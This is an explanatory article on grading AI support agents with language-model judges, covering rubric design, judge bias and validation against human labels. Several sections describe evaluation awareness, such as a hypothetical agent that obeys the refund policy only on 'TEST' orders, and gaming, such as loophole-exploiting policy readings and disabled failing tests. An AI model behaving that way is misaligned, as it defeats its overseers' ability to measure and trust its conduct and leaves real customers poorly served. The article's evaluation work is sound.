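# Grading AI agents with language-model judges: bias, human validation, gaming and evaluation awareness

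## What a judge model does when it grades an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works over several steps with tools, such as one that looks up an order and another that issues a refund. Teams that build agents test them by running them on set tasks and scoring the results. Ordinary test code can confirm that a refund exists, but it can't check whether the customer understood why the refund was smaller than expected. Many teams use a second language model, the judge, to assess qualities like this. The judge reads a record of the agent's work and returns a score. Engineers also call it a grader, an autograder or a verifier, and they call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

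The term "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). In that paper, GPT-4 graded chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions. It agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. A judge grading an agent has to read more than chat answers, because it also has to follow the agent's tool calls and often apply a company policy.

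### The refund agent

A hypothetical online shop has a support agent that handles refunds. The agent can look up an order, read the refund policy and issue a refund. The policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. It also requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and get their agreement to the amount before issuing a refund.

The shop has 1,000 conversations to score. A database check shows whether the agent issued the refund and for how much. A judge decides whether the explanation was clear and whether the agent followed the refund policy during the conversation. Each requirement the judge checks is a criterion, and the list of criteria for a task is its rubric. Human reviewers apply the same criteria to a separate random sample of 200 conversations. Their verdicts, called human labels, are the standard for evaluating the judge.

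Labelling 200 conversations rather than all of them saves time. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), experienced data scientists reviewed transcripts of a retail support agent, and each transcript took about 20 minutes. At that pace, 200 conversations would take about 67 hours and 1,000 would take about 333. The actual time is probably longer, since those reviewers only had to check errors that a judge had already flagged.

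### Tasks, attempts, transcripts and outcomes

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the parts of an evaluation. A task is a single test with defined inputs and a definition of success. In one task, for example, a customer might want a refund for a kettle that arrived 12 days ago. Each attempt at the task is a trial. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including messages, tool calls and tool results. The outcome is the state of the world after the trial.

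What an agent says in its transcript may not match the outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells a customer at the end of a conversation that their flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader that read only the messages would pass the agent even if it had booked nothing.

An evaluation tests both the model and the software around it, which feeds the model inputs, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Changing that software can affect the score as much as changing the model can.

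Because a model's output varies from run to run, one attempt per task reveals little about reliability. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated retail and airline support, proposed measuring reliability with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If the agent succeeded in c of n recorded attempts, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The benchmark then averages these estimates over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, estimated as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

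Suppose the refund agent handles the kettle request correctly in 6 of 8 attempts. For k = 3, pass@3 is 100%, because any three attempts include a success. Pass^3 is about 36%, because 20 of the 56 possible sets of three attempts contain only successes. A programmer who can discard bad drafts may care about pass@3, but a shop whose customers each get one conversation should care about something closer to pass^3. In the original experiments, GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

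### Code, judge models and people

A grader scores some part of the transcript or the outcome, and most agent evaluations combine several. The strengths and weaknesses below follow Anthropic's guide and OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*.

| Grader | Question about the refund agent | Does well | Does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Does the refund exist, for the right amount? | Fast, cheap and repeatable; easy to debug | Rejects valid answers in an unexpected form; misses nuance |
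| Judge model | Was the explanation clear? | Copes with free text and with many acceptable answers; scales | Can vary between runs; costs more than code; needs checking against people |
| Human reviewer | Was the explanation clear? | Highest-quality judgment; the standard for the judge | Slow and expensive; experts disagree |

Anthropic advises grading with code where possible, a judge model where necessary, and people sparingly, to validate the rest. Code can still produce a wrong score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, but some of the benchmark's tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly, and its grading code rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed these problems and made the software around the model less restrictive, the score rose to 95%.

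Anthropic sketches an evaluation that uses both code and a judge to grade an agent handling a refund request. Code checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, that the agent called the identity check and kept the refund to 100 or less, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. A judge checks that the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answers on the policy it had looked up. The team can then require every grader to pass, set a threshold for a weighted total, or combine the two approaches.

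τ-bench grades an agent by comparing the final database with the one correct end state and looking for required information in the agent's replies. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that these checks may not be enough, because an agent could pass after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the policy.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often correct outcomes hide faults of this kind. It ran seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance, and scored the outcome separately from the process. Of 840 runs, 69.29% reached the right outcome, but only 13.81% did so and also followed the required process. Four in five runs with the right outcome therefore failed the process check. That check is strict, because one failed finding, however minor, fails the whole process. Some of the findings also come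 from a judge that can be wrong. A more lenient rule would produce a smaller gap, but graders would still need to look beyond the database, because a missing disclosure leaves no trace there.

Checks on tool use have a similar blind spot. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) scored 17 models on 500 support scenarios in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*. Their rule-based checker tested whether the agent had called every required tool, whether it had recovered from any call to a tool it did not have, and whether the conversation had reached an end. Ministral-8B, a small open model, passed 86.8% of the time. Five judges also assessed whether the agent completed the task and followed the workflow, and on average they passed Ministral-8B 10.8% of the time. Their individual pass rates ranged from 6.6% to 17.0%, all far below the checker's.

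Anthropic and CXBench differ on how much of an agent's path to grade. Anthropic recommends grading what the agent produced and warns against insisting on a particular sequence of tool calls, since agents often find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. In its example, a flight-booking task, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result, but failed the test as written. CXBench, by contrast, starts from a case in which the law prescribes part of the path. For the refund agent, the rubric should include steps that the policy demands, such as getting the customer's agreement, but not steps that a designer merely expected, such as looking up the order before reading the policy.

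Even "kept to the refund policy" can be split between code and the judge. In CXBench, code checks the order of events, whether the agent was allowed to use a tool, and whether what the system submitted matches what the customer confirmed. The judge grades the requirements that depend on meaning, such as a ban on misleading promises. For the shop's policy, code can compare the refund date with the delivery date, while the judge decides whether a customer who wrote "fine, whatever" had agreed to the amount.

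### What the judge receives and returns

A judge is usually a general-purpose model with a long prompt. For the refund agent, that prompt would contain the criteria, the refund policy, the transcript and instructions on the form of the answer. The designer first has to decide what else to include. Laskar and colleagues, for example, add any serious failure that the rule-based checker found and withhold the name of the model that produced the transcript.

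Another choice is how much of the transcript the judge sees at once. Pisupati and colleagues had their judges assess one step at a time. For each step, the judge saw what the agent had known at that point, including the available tools, and what the agent did next, but nothing later. This suits a judge that has to catch mistakes during a conversation. But a reasonable intermediate step can look like an error, and in one of their examples a judge flagged such a step prematurely. The refund shop grades finished conversations, so its judge can read the whole record.

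What comes back also varies. The simplest result is a verdict, pass or fail, or a number. Most designs ask for reasons as well:

- In *Counsel*, the judge writes a short critique of the step and then a yes-or-no verdict on whether it contains an error.
- In *CXBench*, the judge works through a checklist written for the task and returns a finding for each requirement, with the evidence from the transcript.
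- In the study by Laskar and colleagues, the judge labels how the task ended, gives five scores from 1 to 5 (for workflow adherence and communication quality, among others) and flags any action that the agent invented. Code then turns these into a pass or a fail. A pass requires, among other things, at least 4 for workflow adherence and no invented actions.

For the refund agent, a useful result for one conversation might be "Policy adherence: fail. The agent made the refund call before the customer replied about the amount." A reviewer can check that against the transcript in a few seconds, which is the main benefit of asking for evidence. But the judge's reasons deserve less trust than its verdict. When reviewers in *Counsel* checked errors that judges had flagged, they agreed with the strongest judge on where the error was roughly 88% of the time, and with its reasoning only about 65%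 of the time.

### Scoring one answer, comparing two, or using a reference

Zheng and colleagues described three formats for the judge's question, and OpenAI's guide still uses them.

In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer or transcript without comparing it to others, for example by checking whether a conversation followed the refund policy. The results are easy to add up over many conversations. However, the judge may miss small differences between two good answers, and the scores may shift if the team changes the judge model.

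In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. The shop could use it to check whether the new version of its agent explains a refusal more clearly than the old one. A comparison can reveal differences that separate scores would hide, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of versions, from 3 for three versions to 45 for ten. The judge may also show position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of its position in the prompt. A more basic problem for the refund policy is that the better of two conversations may still break the rules, and the shop can't tell from a list of winners how often that happens.

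Reference-guided grading gives the judge a reference answer to compare against, and a team can combine it with either of the other formats. It helps most where the judge might not work out the right answer unaided. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. With a reference solution, it did so in 3. The test was tiny and the model is old, but a reference could plausibly help with refunds too, because a judge given the correct refund amount need not recompute the restocking fee. A reference for a whole conversation is harder to write, because two customers with the same problem will ask different questions and a good agent will answer them differently.

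The shop wants to know what share of 1,000 conversations meets each criterion, so single-answer grading with pass/fail verdicts fits best. OpenAI recommends pairwise comparison or pass/fail verdicts as more reliable ways to use a judge.

### Three reasons why a score can be wrong

Suppose the judge passes 900 of the 1,000 conversations on policy adherence. That figure can mislead the shop in three ways, and each needs a different check.

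A judge can grade a conversation incorrectly. For example, a customer ordered a lamp 35 days ago and received it 28 days ago. The agent correctly issues a refund, because the policy's time limit runs from delivery. The judge counts from the order date and fails the conversation. Mistakes like this one make the agent's score too low, and mistaken passes make it too high.

**Gaming** is a rise in the judge's score without a matching rise in the quality it is supposed to measure, whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose the judge tends to rate an explanation as clear when it quotes the policy. The shop's engineers, with no intention of cheating, try dozens of versions of the agent's instructions and keep the one that scores best, which makes the agent paste a paragraph of policy into every reply. The agent's clarity score goes up, but customers understand their refunds no better.

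**Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. It distorts a score when the model behaves differently as a result. Suppose every order number in the shop's test conversations starts with "TEST". The agent notices and always asks the customer to agree to the amount before it issues a refund, but it often skips this step with real customers. Even though the judge grades every test conversation correctly, the score overstates how well the agent treats the shop's real customers.

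NAAIMES, an international network for the science of AI evaluation, also gives separate advice on validating judges against people, on models that exploit loopholes, and on models that react to signs of a test in its best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its examples of loopholes, such as disabling a failing test, involve the test environment more than the judge, but they also let a model raise its score without doing the work.

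The distinction matters because human labels do not catch all three problems. Reviewers who know the policy would spot the mistake about the lamp. They would also notice the pasted policy text, provided they label conversations from the current agent rather than from before the engineers' search. But they would miss the problem with the "TEST" orders, because they would read the same well-behaved transcripts as the judge and agree with its verdicts. The shop would learn of that problem only by comparing how the agent behaves with and without those order numbers.

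## Writing criteria for clarity and policy adherence

The refund shop wants to know whether its agent followed the policy and whether it explained the refund clearly. Both questions are too broad to give to a judge. An agent can break one rule and follow three others in the same conversation, and asking for a single verdict leaves the weight of each rule up to the judge. The shop needs narrower criteria, worded so that two people would apply them the same way.

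### What code can check instead

When code can check a criterion, teams don't need a judge or the human labels to validate one. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, an opinionated guide based on their teaching, say that a judge needs more than 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance. They advise teams to use judges only for failures that persist after the obvious fixes to the agent's instructions.

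How much of the grading code can do depends on the records available. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model try to match 75 criteria for news summaries, medical conversations and chat to four simple text checks, such as one for repeated phrases. The model found no suitable check for any of the criteria. An agent with tools leaves database entries and a log of its calls, so code has more to check.

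A team can also create new records. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) gives agents in a customer-service benchmark a tool for requesting permission and receiving the answer as structured data instead of free text. If the refund shop showed customers a button marked "Accept $36", code could confirm their agreement without a judge having to read a written reply.

### Splitting the two demands

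Suppose the shop's policy also sets a 10% restocking fee for opened items and requires the agent to email a breakdown after every refund. Each broad demand is then split into a database check, a tool-call check and two criteria for the judge to grade.

| Demand | Graded by | The conversation passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the policy | Database check | Any refund was within 30 days of delivery and equals the price less any restocking fee |
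| Followed the policy | Tool-call check | A successful identity check came before the refund call |
| Followed the policy | Judge | The customer agreed to the amount before the refund call |
| Followed the policy | Judge | Everything the agent told the customer about the refund rules matches the policy |
| Explained clearly | Database check | The amount the agent gave the customer matches the refund record |
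| Explained clearly | Tool-call check | The agent emailed the breakdown after any refund |
| Explained clearly | Judge | If the refund was less than the price, the agent gave the reason that applied to this order |
| Explained clearly | Judge | The agent answered every question the customer asked about the refund |

The code checks for clarity catch an explanation that states the wrong amount, but they miss a confusing explanation that states the right one.

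An agent that refuses every customer passes the first database check, so the shop needs a matching check for eligible customers who accepted the amount and never got their money. Anthropic advises testing both the cases where a behaviour should occur and those where it shouldn't. When its engineers built tests for web search, they included questions that Claude should look up and questions it should answer from memory, because testing only the first kind could have produced a model that searches for almost everything.

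Sources disagree about when to write criteria. Anthropic recommends writing evaluations before the agent can pass them. Husain and Shankar generally advise against this, because nobody can predict how a language model will fail. They recommend having an expert read at least 100 conversations, note what went wrong and group the notes into types of failure. They also point to research on "criteria drift", people's tendency to change their criteria after seeing some outputs. But they make an exception for constraints that a team knows in advance, and a refund policy consists mostly of these. The shop can draft its policy criteria from the policy, then read conversations to find out what confuses customers.

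Splitting a broad criterion into separate ones makes a failure easier to act on, since an engineer learns more from "no identity check" than from "policy adherence: fail". It also helps because judges tend to misread compound criteria. But it may not make judges agree more. When Han and Kim presented a rubric as a list of separate sub-criteria, agreement among their five judges fell slightly on two of three datasets.

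### Pass/fail or a scale

Husain and Shankar favor pass/fail verdicts over rating scales. They argue that with scales, reviewers differ on what separates a 3 from a 4 and choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions, and that teams need larger samples to detect a change.

*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, compared judges with human graders using macro F1, a measure of agreement that gives each possible verdict equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The judges scored 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with a third verdict for partial credit. Some of that gap comes from the measure, since guessing among three options scores lower than guessing between two, but the result still gives no reason to add a partial-credit verdict.

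Anthropic recommends partial credit. In its example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. The shop can record that difference without a rating scale by counting how many of the eight checks a conversation passes. Husain and Shankar suggest the same approach for factual accuracy, with a separate check for each expected fact. The count shouldn't replace the individual results, because skipping the identity check is worse than forgetting the email, even if the conversation passes the other seven checks in both cases.

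### One judge call or several

Four criteria can be judged in a single prompt or in four separate ones. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each dimension of a task. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested this on student essays in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as judges. They measured agreement with human scores by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters rank everything in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

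On the first essay task, separate calls agreed better with people in eight of ten comparisons, but by no more than 0.05. Adding context and three example essays to the separate calls helped GPT-4o more, raising agreement by 0.05 to 0.11. The same additions didn't raise agreement for Llama and sometimes lowered it slightly. Both models are old, and grading essays differs from grading transcripts, so the shop should treat separate calls as a sensible default and test whether examples help its own judge.

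This takes four times as many calls, or 4,000 for the shop's 1,000 conversations. The calls are cheap for short texts. Han and Kim's study used almost 130,000 judge requests, and the evaluation calls cost about $237. A refund transcript with all its tool results is longer, and each of the four calls has to include it.

### What the judge needs to see

Suppose the judge is given only the agent's last message: "I've refunded $36 to your card." The agent may have done everything right, or it may have skipped the identity check, issued the refund before the customer agreed to the amount, or never issued it at all. The message is the same in every case, so no judge, however capable, can tell which one happened.

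*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls a report of a booking that doesn't exist, as in Anthropic's example, a "false success". *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a correct outcome that hides a breach of procedure, as in most of CXBench's successful runs, a "corrupt success". It found that corrupt successes made up 27% to 78% of apparent successes on τ-bench, depending on the model.

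Each judged criterion needs its own evidence. To decide whether the customer agreed in time, the judge needs the messages and the refund call in the order they occurred. To check what the agent told the customer about the rules, it needs the policy that applied on the day of the conversation. If the shop has since cut its refund window from 30 days to 14, a judge given the new policy will fail agents that correctly quoted 30. To assess the reason for a smaller refund, the judge needs the refund record, including the price and the fee.

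This evidence covers the steps the agent took as well as the result. Like Anthropic, Husain and Shankar prefer to grade results, and they tell reviewers to ask whether an appointment exists rather than whether a tool call succeeded. But grading only results would miss too many policy breaches. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* relabelled runs of τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench, and found at least one policy breach in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model. The labels matched a human baseline on 27 of the 30 runs compared, so the exact count is uncertain, but breaches were clearly common.

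Grading by result can also be too rigid. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) describes an airline task whose correct outcome was a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. In one attempt, GPT-5 issued that certificate but scored zero. It had interpreted the policy as requiring a flight change first, and that change made the final database differ from the expected one.

### An answer for missing evidence

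Sometimes the judge won't have the evidence it needs. A log may break off halfway, or the customer may have agreed to the amount in a phone call that the transcript doesn't include. A judge that can answer only pass or fail then has to guess, so Anthropic recommends letting it return "Unknown".

*Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark of the values that agents display, is stricter. The judge must record where the evidence is, and gives 0 both when the agent didn't satisfy a criterion and when there is no observable evidence. This works if the record is complete, because a customer's agreement that doesn't appear in a full transcript didn't happen, and the agent should fail. But if half the transcript is missing, failing the agent would penalize it for a logging fault.

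The shop should therefore reserve "unknown" for gaps in the record and report those cases separately. If the judge passes 900 conversations, fails 60 and returns "unknown" for 40, the true pass rate could be anywhere from 90% to 94%, even if all its other verdicts are correct. Human reviewers need the same third option, or their labels won't be comparable with the judge's.

### Repairing a vague criterion

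The first judged criterion in the table, "The customer agreed to the amount before the refund call," is harder to apply than it looks. For example, a customer returns an opened $40 kettle, and the agent writes that the refund will be $36 after the restocking fee. The customer replies, "OK, and how long does that take?" The agent issues the refund and answers that it takes five days.

One reviewer passes the conversation because the customer said "OK" and raised no objection. Another fails it because the agent never asked for a decision and the customer was only following along. Both have applied the criterion as written, so it fails Anthropic's test of a good task, which is whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict. A later section covers how to measure such disagreement.

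A repaired version could read:

> Pass if, before the refund call, the agent stated the amount the customer would receive and the customer then told it to go ahead or said yes when asked whether to go ahead. Reluctant agreement counts, but "OK" followed by another question does not. If the amount changed, the customer must have agreed to the new amount. Answer "unknown" if messages from before the refund call are missing.

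Under this version, the kettle conversation fails. A customer who answers "fine, whatever" to "Shall I refund $36?" counts as agreeing. The criterion would work just as well if the shop had made the opposite choice about "OK". Anthropic advises that everything a grader checks should be clear from the task description, so the shop should also add its definition of agreement to the agent's instructions.

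Han and Kim identified the criteria on which five judges disagreed most and had another model rewrite them, without using any human labels. On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among several raters, rose by 0.069), but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. A model can help find a vague criterion, but someone who knows what the evaluation is meant to measure has to decide what the criterion should mean.

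### When the policy allows two answers

Even a carefully worded criterion will have the same gaps as the policy it is based on. Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench by finding a loophole. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, so the agent was supposed to refuse a distressed customer who wanted to travel two days later. But according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the policy also let any passenger change cabin and let passengers outside basic economy change flights. The model upgraded the customer first and then moved the flights, which cost the customer more but got them the dates they needed.

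Whether the agent followed the policy depends on how one reads it. In the announcement, Anthropic calls the solution legitimate but adds that in other contexts a path around a constraint could count as gaming. Anthropic is more critical in the system card, the technical report on the model, where it describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions and reports a second loophole in which the model cancelled a booking and made a new one. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out any path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. Anthropic advises against using the airline tasks to compare models or to measure policy adherence.

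Cao's audit of τ²-bench suggests that such gaps are common in complicated policies. It found 15 in the airline policy and two in the retail policy, and seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on a gap. Three models passed 37% of their attempts at those seven tasks and 51% of their attempts at the rest. The difference was about 5 percentage points for two of the models and 32 for GPT-5, which was the strongest on the other tasks. Seven tasks is a small sample, and deciding which readings of a policy are defensible takes judgment. Still, extra difficulty alone would not explain why the strongest model's pass rate dropped the most.

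τ³-bench revised all seven tasks without changing the policy. In one, the customer now asks for the upgrade and then the flight change, and the agent should comply. In another, the customer refuses any upgrade, and the agent should leave the booking alone. Cao would instead add a sentence to the policy, telling agents not to propose an upgrade as a workaround unless the customer explicitly asks for it. That differs from the wording Anthropic tested, which closes the route for everyone. A judge could apply either rule, but they are different policies, and the airline has to choose between them. The person who writes the rubric shouldn't make that choice by accident.

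Cao's audit puts four questions to each clause of a policy, and the refund shop can use them before anyone labels a conversation:

- Does the clause cover the situation? The shop's policy may not mention someone who received the item as a gift.
- Does it settle the edge cases? A customer may ask on day 30 and get an answer on day 31.
- Does it combine clearly with other clauses? If the shop also exchanges items for up to 60 days, an agent could exchange a lamp on day 40 and refund the replacement a week later.
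- Does it rest on an unstated assumption? "Delivery" may or may not include leaving the parcel with a neighbour.

Sometimes the shop can use software to close a gap in its policy instead. The two gaps in the retail policy affected no scores in Cao's audit, because the tools rejected the calls that would have exploited them. If the shop's refund tool rejected refunds for replacement items once the original item's 30 days had passed, neither the agent nor the judge would have to interpret that clause.

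### Judges that reject conforming work

A judge can find faults that aren't there even when it has a clear criterion and the right evidence. Jin and Chen (2026) measured this in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, using over 700 small programming tasks from three benchmarks. They paired each written requirement with one program known to be correct and one known to contain a bug. Five models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two small open models) then judged whether each program met its requirement, without running it.

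When the prompt asked only for yes or no, the models wrongly rejected 25% to 75% of correct programs, depending on the model and the benchmark. They wrongly accepted 2% to 40% of faulty ones, and in most cases under 11%. Suppose 900 of the shop's 1,000 conversations followed the policy. If the refund judge had the same error rates as GPT-4o on HumanEval, one of the benchmarks, it would pass only about 667.

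Judges often rejected more correct programs when the prompt asked for more output. On HumanEval, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% of correct programs with the plain prompt, 59% when it also had to explain its verdict, and 73% when the prompt asked for a corrected program after every "no". It accepted almost no faulty programs under any of these prompts. But requiring an explanation barely changed Gemini's false rejection rate and lowered one open model's. The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the study doesn't show what happens when a judge sets out its evidence first.

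Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrongly rejecting programs. In almost half, the stated reason was an error in the program's logic, often with no example to demonstrate it. Another 14% were based on a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13% on a supposed mistake at a boundary value, and 12% on a misreading of the task.

The rates themselves won't carry over to refund conversations. The programs were short, the models are no longer current, and tests can establish whether a program works in a way that nothing can establish whether "OK" meant yes. Evidence from other fields is mixed:

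- For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), researchers compared three judges with human experts on 100 samples. The judges agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' findings that a rubric item was not met, but with only 22% to 49% of their findings that one was.
- In Han and Kim's study, the official prompt for grading medical conversations, which asks for an explanation before the verdict, agreed less with physicians than the plain rubric did. The two prompts may differ in other ways that matter.
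- In *Agent-ValueBench*, human and judge scores matched on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items. The most common disagreement was a judge giving full marks where people gave half, so there the judge was too lenient.

So the shop can't assume that its judge will be too strict, and will have to check using its 200 labelled conversations. The kinds of mistake seem more likely to carry over from code to refunds than the error rates. A judge that invents requirements for a sorting function could also fail a refund because the agent didn't apologise, which the policy doesn't require. It could also misread a boundary, such as whether day 30 still counts.

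Jin and Chen reduced wrongful rejections by running the original program and the judge's proposed correction on the same tests, and overturning the rejection when the correction was unnecessary. On HumanEval, the average rate of wrongful rejections fell from 55% to 16%, though with most of the models the method also accepted slightly more of the faulty programs. A refund conversation can't be rerun this way, but Jin and Chen also suggest making the judge cite the exact requirement that the work violates, which the shop can do. For every fail on policy adherence, the judge would quote the clause and the message or tool call that broke it, and code would confirm that both quotations exist. This would prevent the judge from failing a conversation under a rule it had made up, although it could still misapply a real clause.

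## Testing the judge for bias

A judge is biased when an irrelevant feature, such as how warmly the agent wrote, pushes its verdicts in one direction. This can happen even when the judge reads the right evidence and quotes a real clause of the policy. Random mistakes partly cancel out over 1,000 conversations, but bias doesn't. Bias can also make a new version of the agent look better than the old one when only the style of its messages has changed.

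### Changing one thing at a time

The shop can start testing for bias before anyone has labelled a conversation, because the test compares two of the judge's own verdicts. The shop takes a conversation the judge has graded, changes only one detail that shouldn't affect the verdict, and has the judge grade it again.

A changed verdict isn't yet evidence of bias, since the judge might have changed its mind anyway. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent each original prompt twice. If CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same on a plain repeat, and RR the share that stay the same after the edit, the effect of the edit is

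E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR.

They call E the excess. Suppose the shop takes 400 conversations and pads the agent's messages with redundant sentences. On a plain repeat, 12 verdicts change (3%), and with the padding 48 change (12%), so the excess is 9 percentage points. If we treat the two counts as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 13 points. With the same percentages but only 100 conversations, it would run from about 2 to 16. Lukassen and colleagues report a bias only when the lower end is above 5 points, and they admit that this threshold is a judgment call. The shop should also count the changes in each direction, because 48 passes that become fails are a different problem from 24 changes each way.

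Their experiment tested 15 judges on pairs of answers, one of which was known to be better. Seven of the judges were ordinary language models. The other eight were typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The results hold some lessons for designing a test:

- It matters which answer carries the edit. When a made-up citation was attached to the worse answer, the typical typed model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, because the model distrusted the citation. On the better answer, the same kind of citation cut accuracy to 41%. A test that had tried only the worse answer would have made the bias look like skill.
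- A neutral edit is a useful control. Notes saying that an answer's author was, for example, a refugee or a woman changed a few of the typed models' verdicts, but so did a note saying "software engineer". The effect came from adding a note at all.
- An edit can change more than it was meant to. A model rewrote some answers in an angry or fearful tone, and the rewrites may also have been less clear, in which case a judge would be right to mark them down.

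Most of the bias studies below ask a judge to choose between two answers, while the shop's judge passes or fails each conversation. The effects may differ in size between the two formats, but the shop can use the same kind of test.

### Answer order

To measure position bias, a tester shows the judge two answers, then shows them again in the opposite order and checks whether the winner changes. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, did this with 21 judges from nine providers, in a study of about 541,000 judgments. The pairs of answers came from three benchmarks: 2,391 from MT-Bench, which records experts' preferences; 350 from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct; and 2,981 from RewardBench, where one answer is marked as better.

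They defined position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the answer in position A, when every pair appears in both orders. On MT-Bench it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Ignoring ties, a bias of 0.192 means one position wins about 69 of every 100 comparisons.

Larger and newer models tended to do better, but not reliably. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, worse than the two-year-old GPT-4o at 0.045. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, although it is from the same family as the least biased judge. Norman and colleagues switched off the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 and six other models normally do before answering, so these models may behave differently in ordinary use.

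Answer order mattered more on harder questions. Among the 16 judges also tested for consistency, the median share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder JudgeBench. The share rose from 8% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B, but fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The consistency test also showed that **a judge can give nearly identical verdicts each time and still be biased**. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability in the study, at 0.992 (1 means identical verdicts every time), but also the largest position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and the second-largest position bias. A judge that always picked answer A would have a reliability of 1. If a team runs its judge three times on the same prompts and gets the same verdicts, it has tested only for random variation and can't conclude that the judge is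 sound. Norman and colleagues recommend measuring both reliability and position bias, with at least three runs and every pair of answers shown in both orders.

Their results on agreement are another reason not to rely on a single figure. On MT-Bench the judges matched the experts' choices 79% to 85% of the time, but after a correction for chance, which a later section explains, agreement was only 0.38 to 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The judges' rankings also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

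Position bias seems to be declining in newer language models. Lukassen and colleagues found an excess of at most 6 points in five language models from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two older ones. But all eight typed decision models showed the bias, at up to 24 points, even though every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order.

The measured bias also depends on the test. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reported a position bias of no more than 0.04 for all five judges tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the two answers in that test were identical and the judge could declare a tie. A judge that recognizes identical answers may still favor one position when the answers are different but close in quality, which is where a bias would do harm.

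The shop grades one conversation at a time, so it can swap the order of answers only when it compares two versions of its agent. For single conversations, it could still reverse the order in which the prompt lists "pass" and "fail".

### Length, formatting and tone

Norman and colleagues also measured verbosity bias, the tendency to prefer longer answers, using the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. This correlation, which is 0 when the two are unrelated, was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They say that in work from 2023, length accounted for 20% to 40% of the variance. If that means variance in the verdicts, the equivalent correlation would be about 0.45 to 0.63, which is far higher.

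The design can't show that length no longer matters. It used one set of instructions for comparing pairs, and Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from it. The answers also differed in content as well as length, so a judge could reward length in some pairs, penalise it in others, and still show a correlation near zero.

Soumik's more controlled test gave a different result for some of the same models. It used 50 pairs of answers, in which one answer was an expanded version of the other and about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have declared each pair a tie. The score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

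| Judge | Norman and colleagues: correlation with length | Soumik: preference for the expanded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

Fifty pairs give only a rough estimate, but +0.44 is far too large to be due to chance. When the shorter answer had its end cut off, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so they could tell when an answer lacked content rather than just padding.

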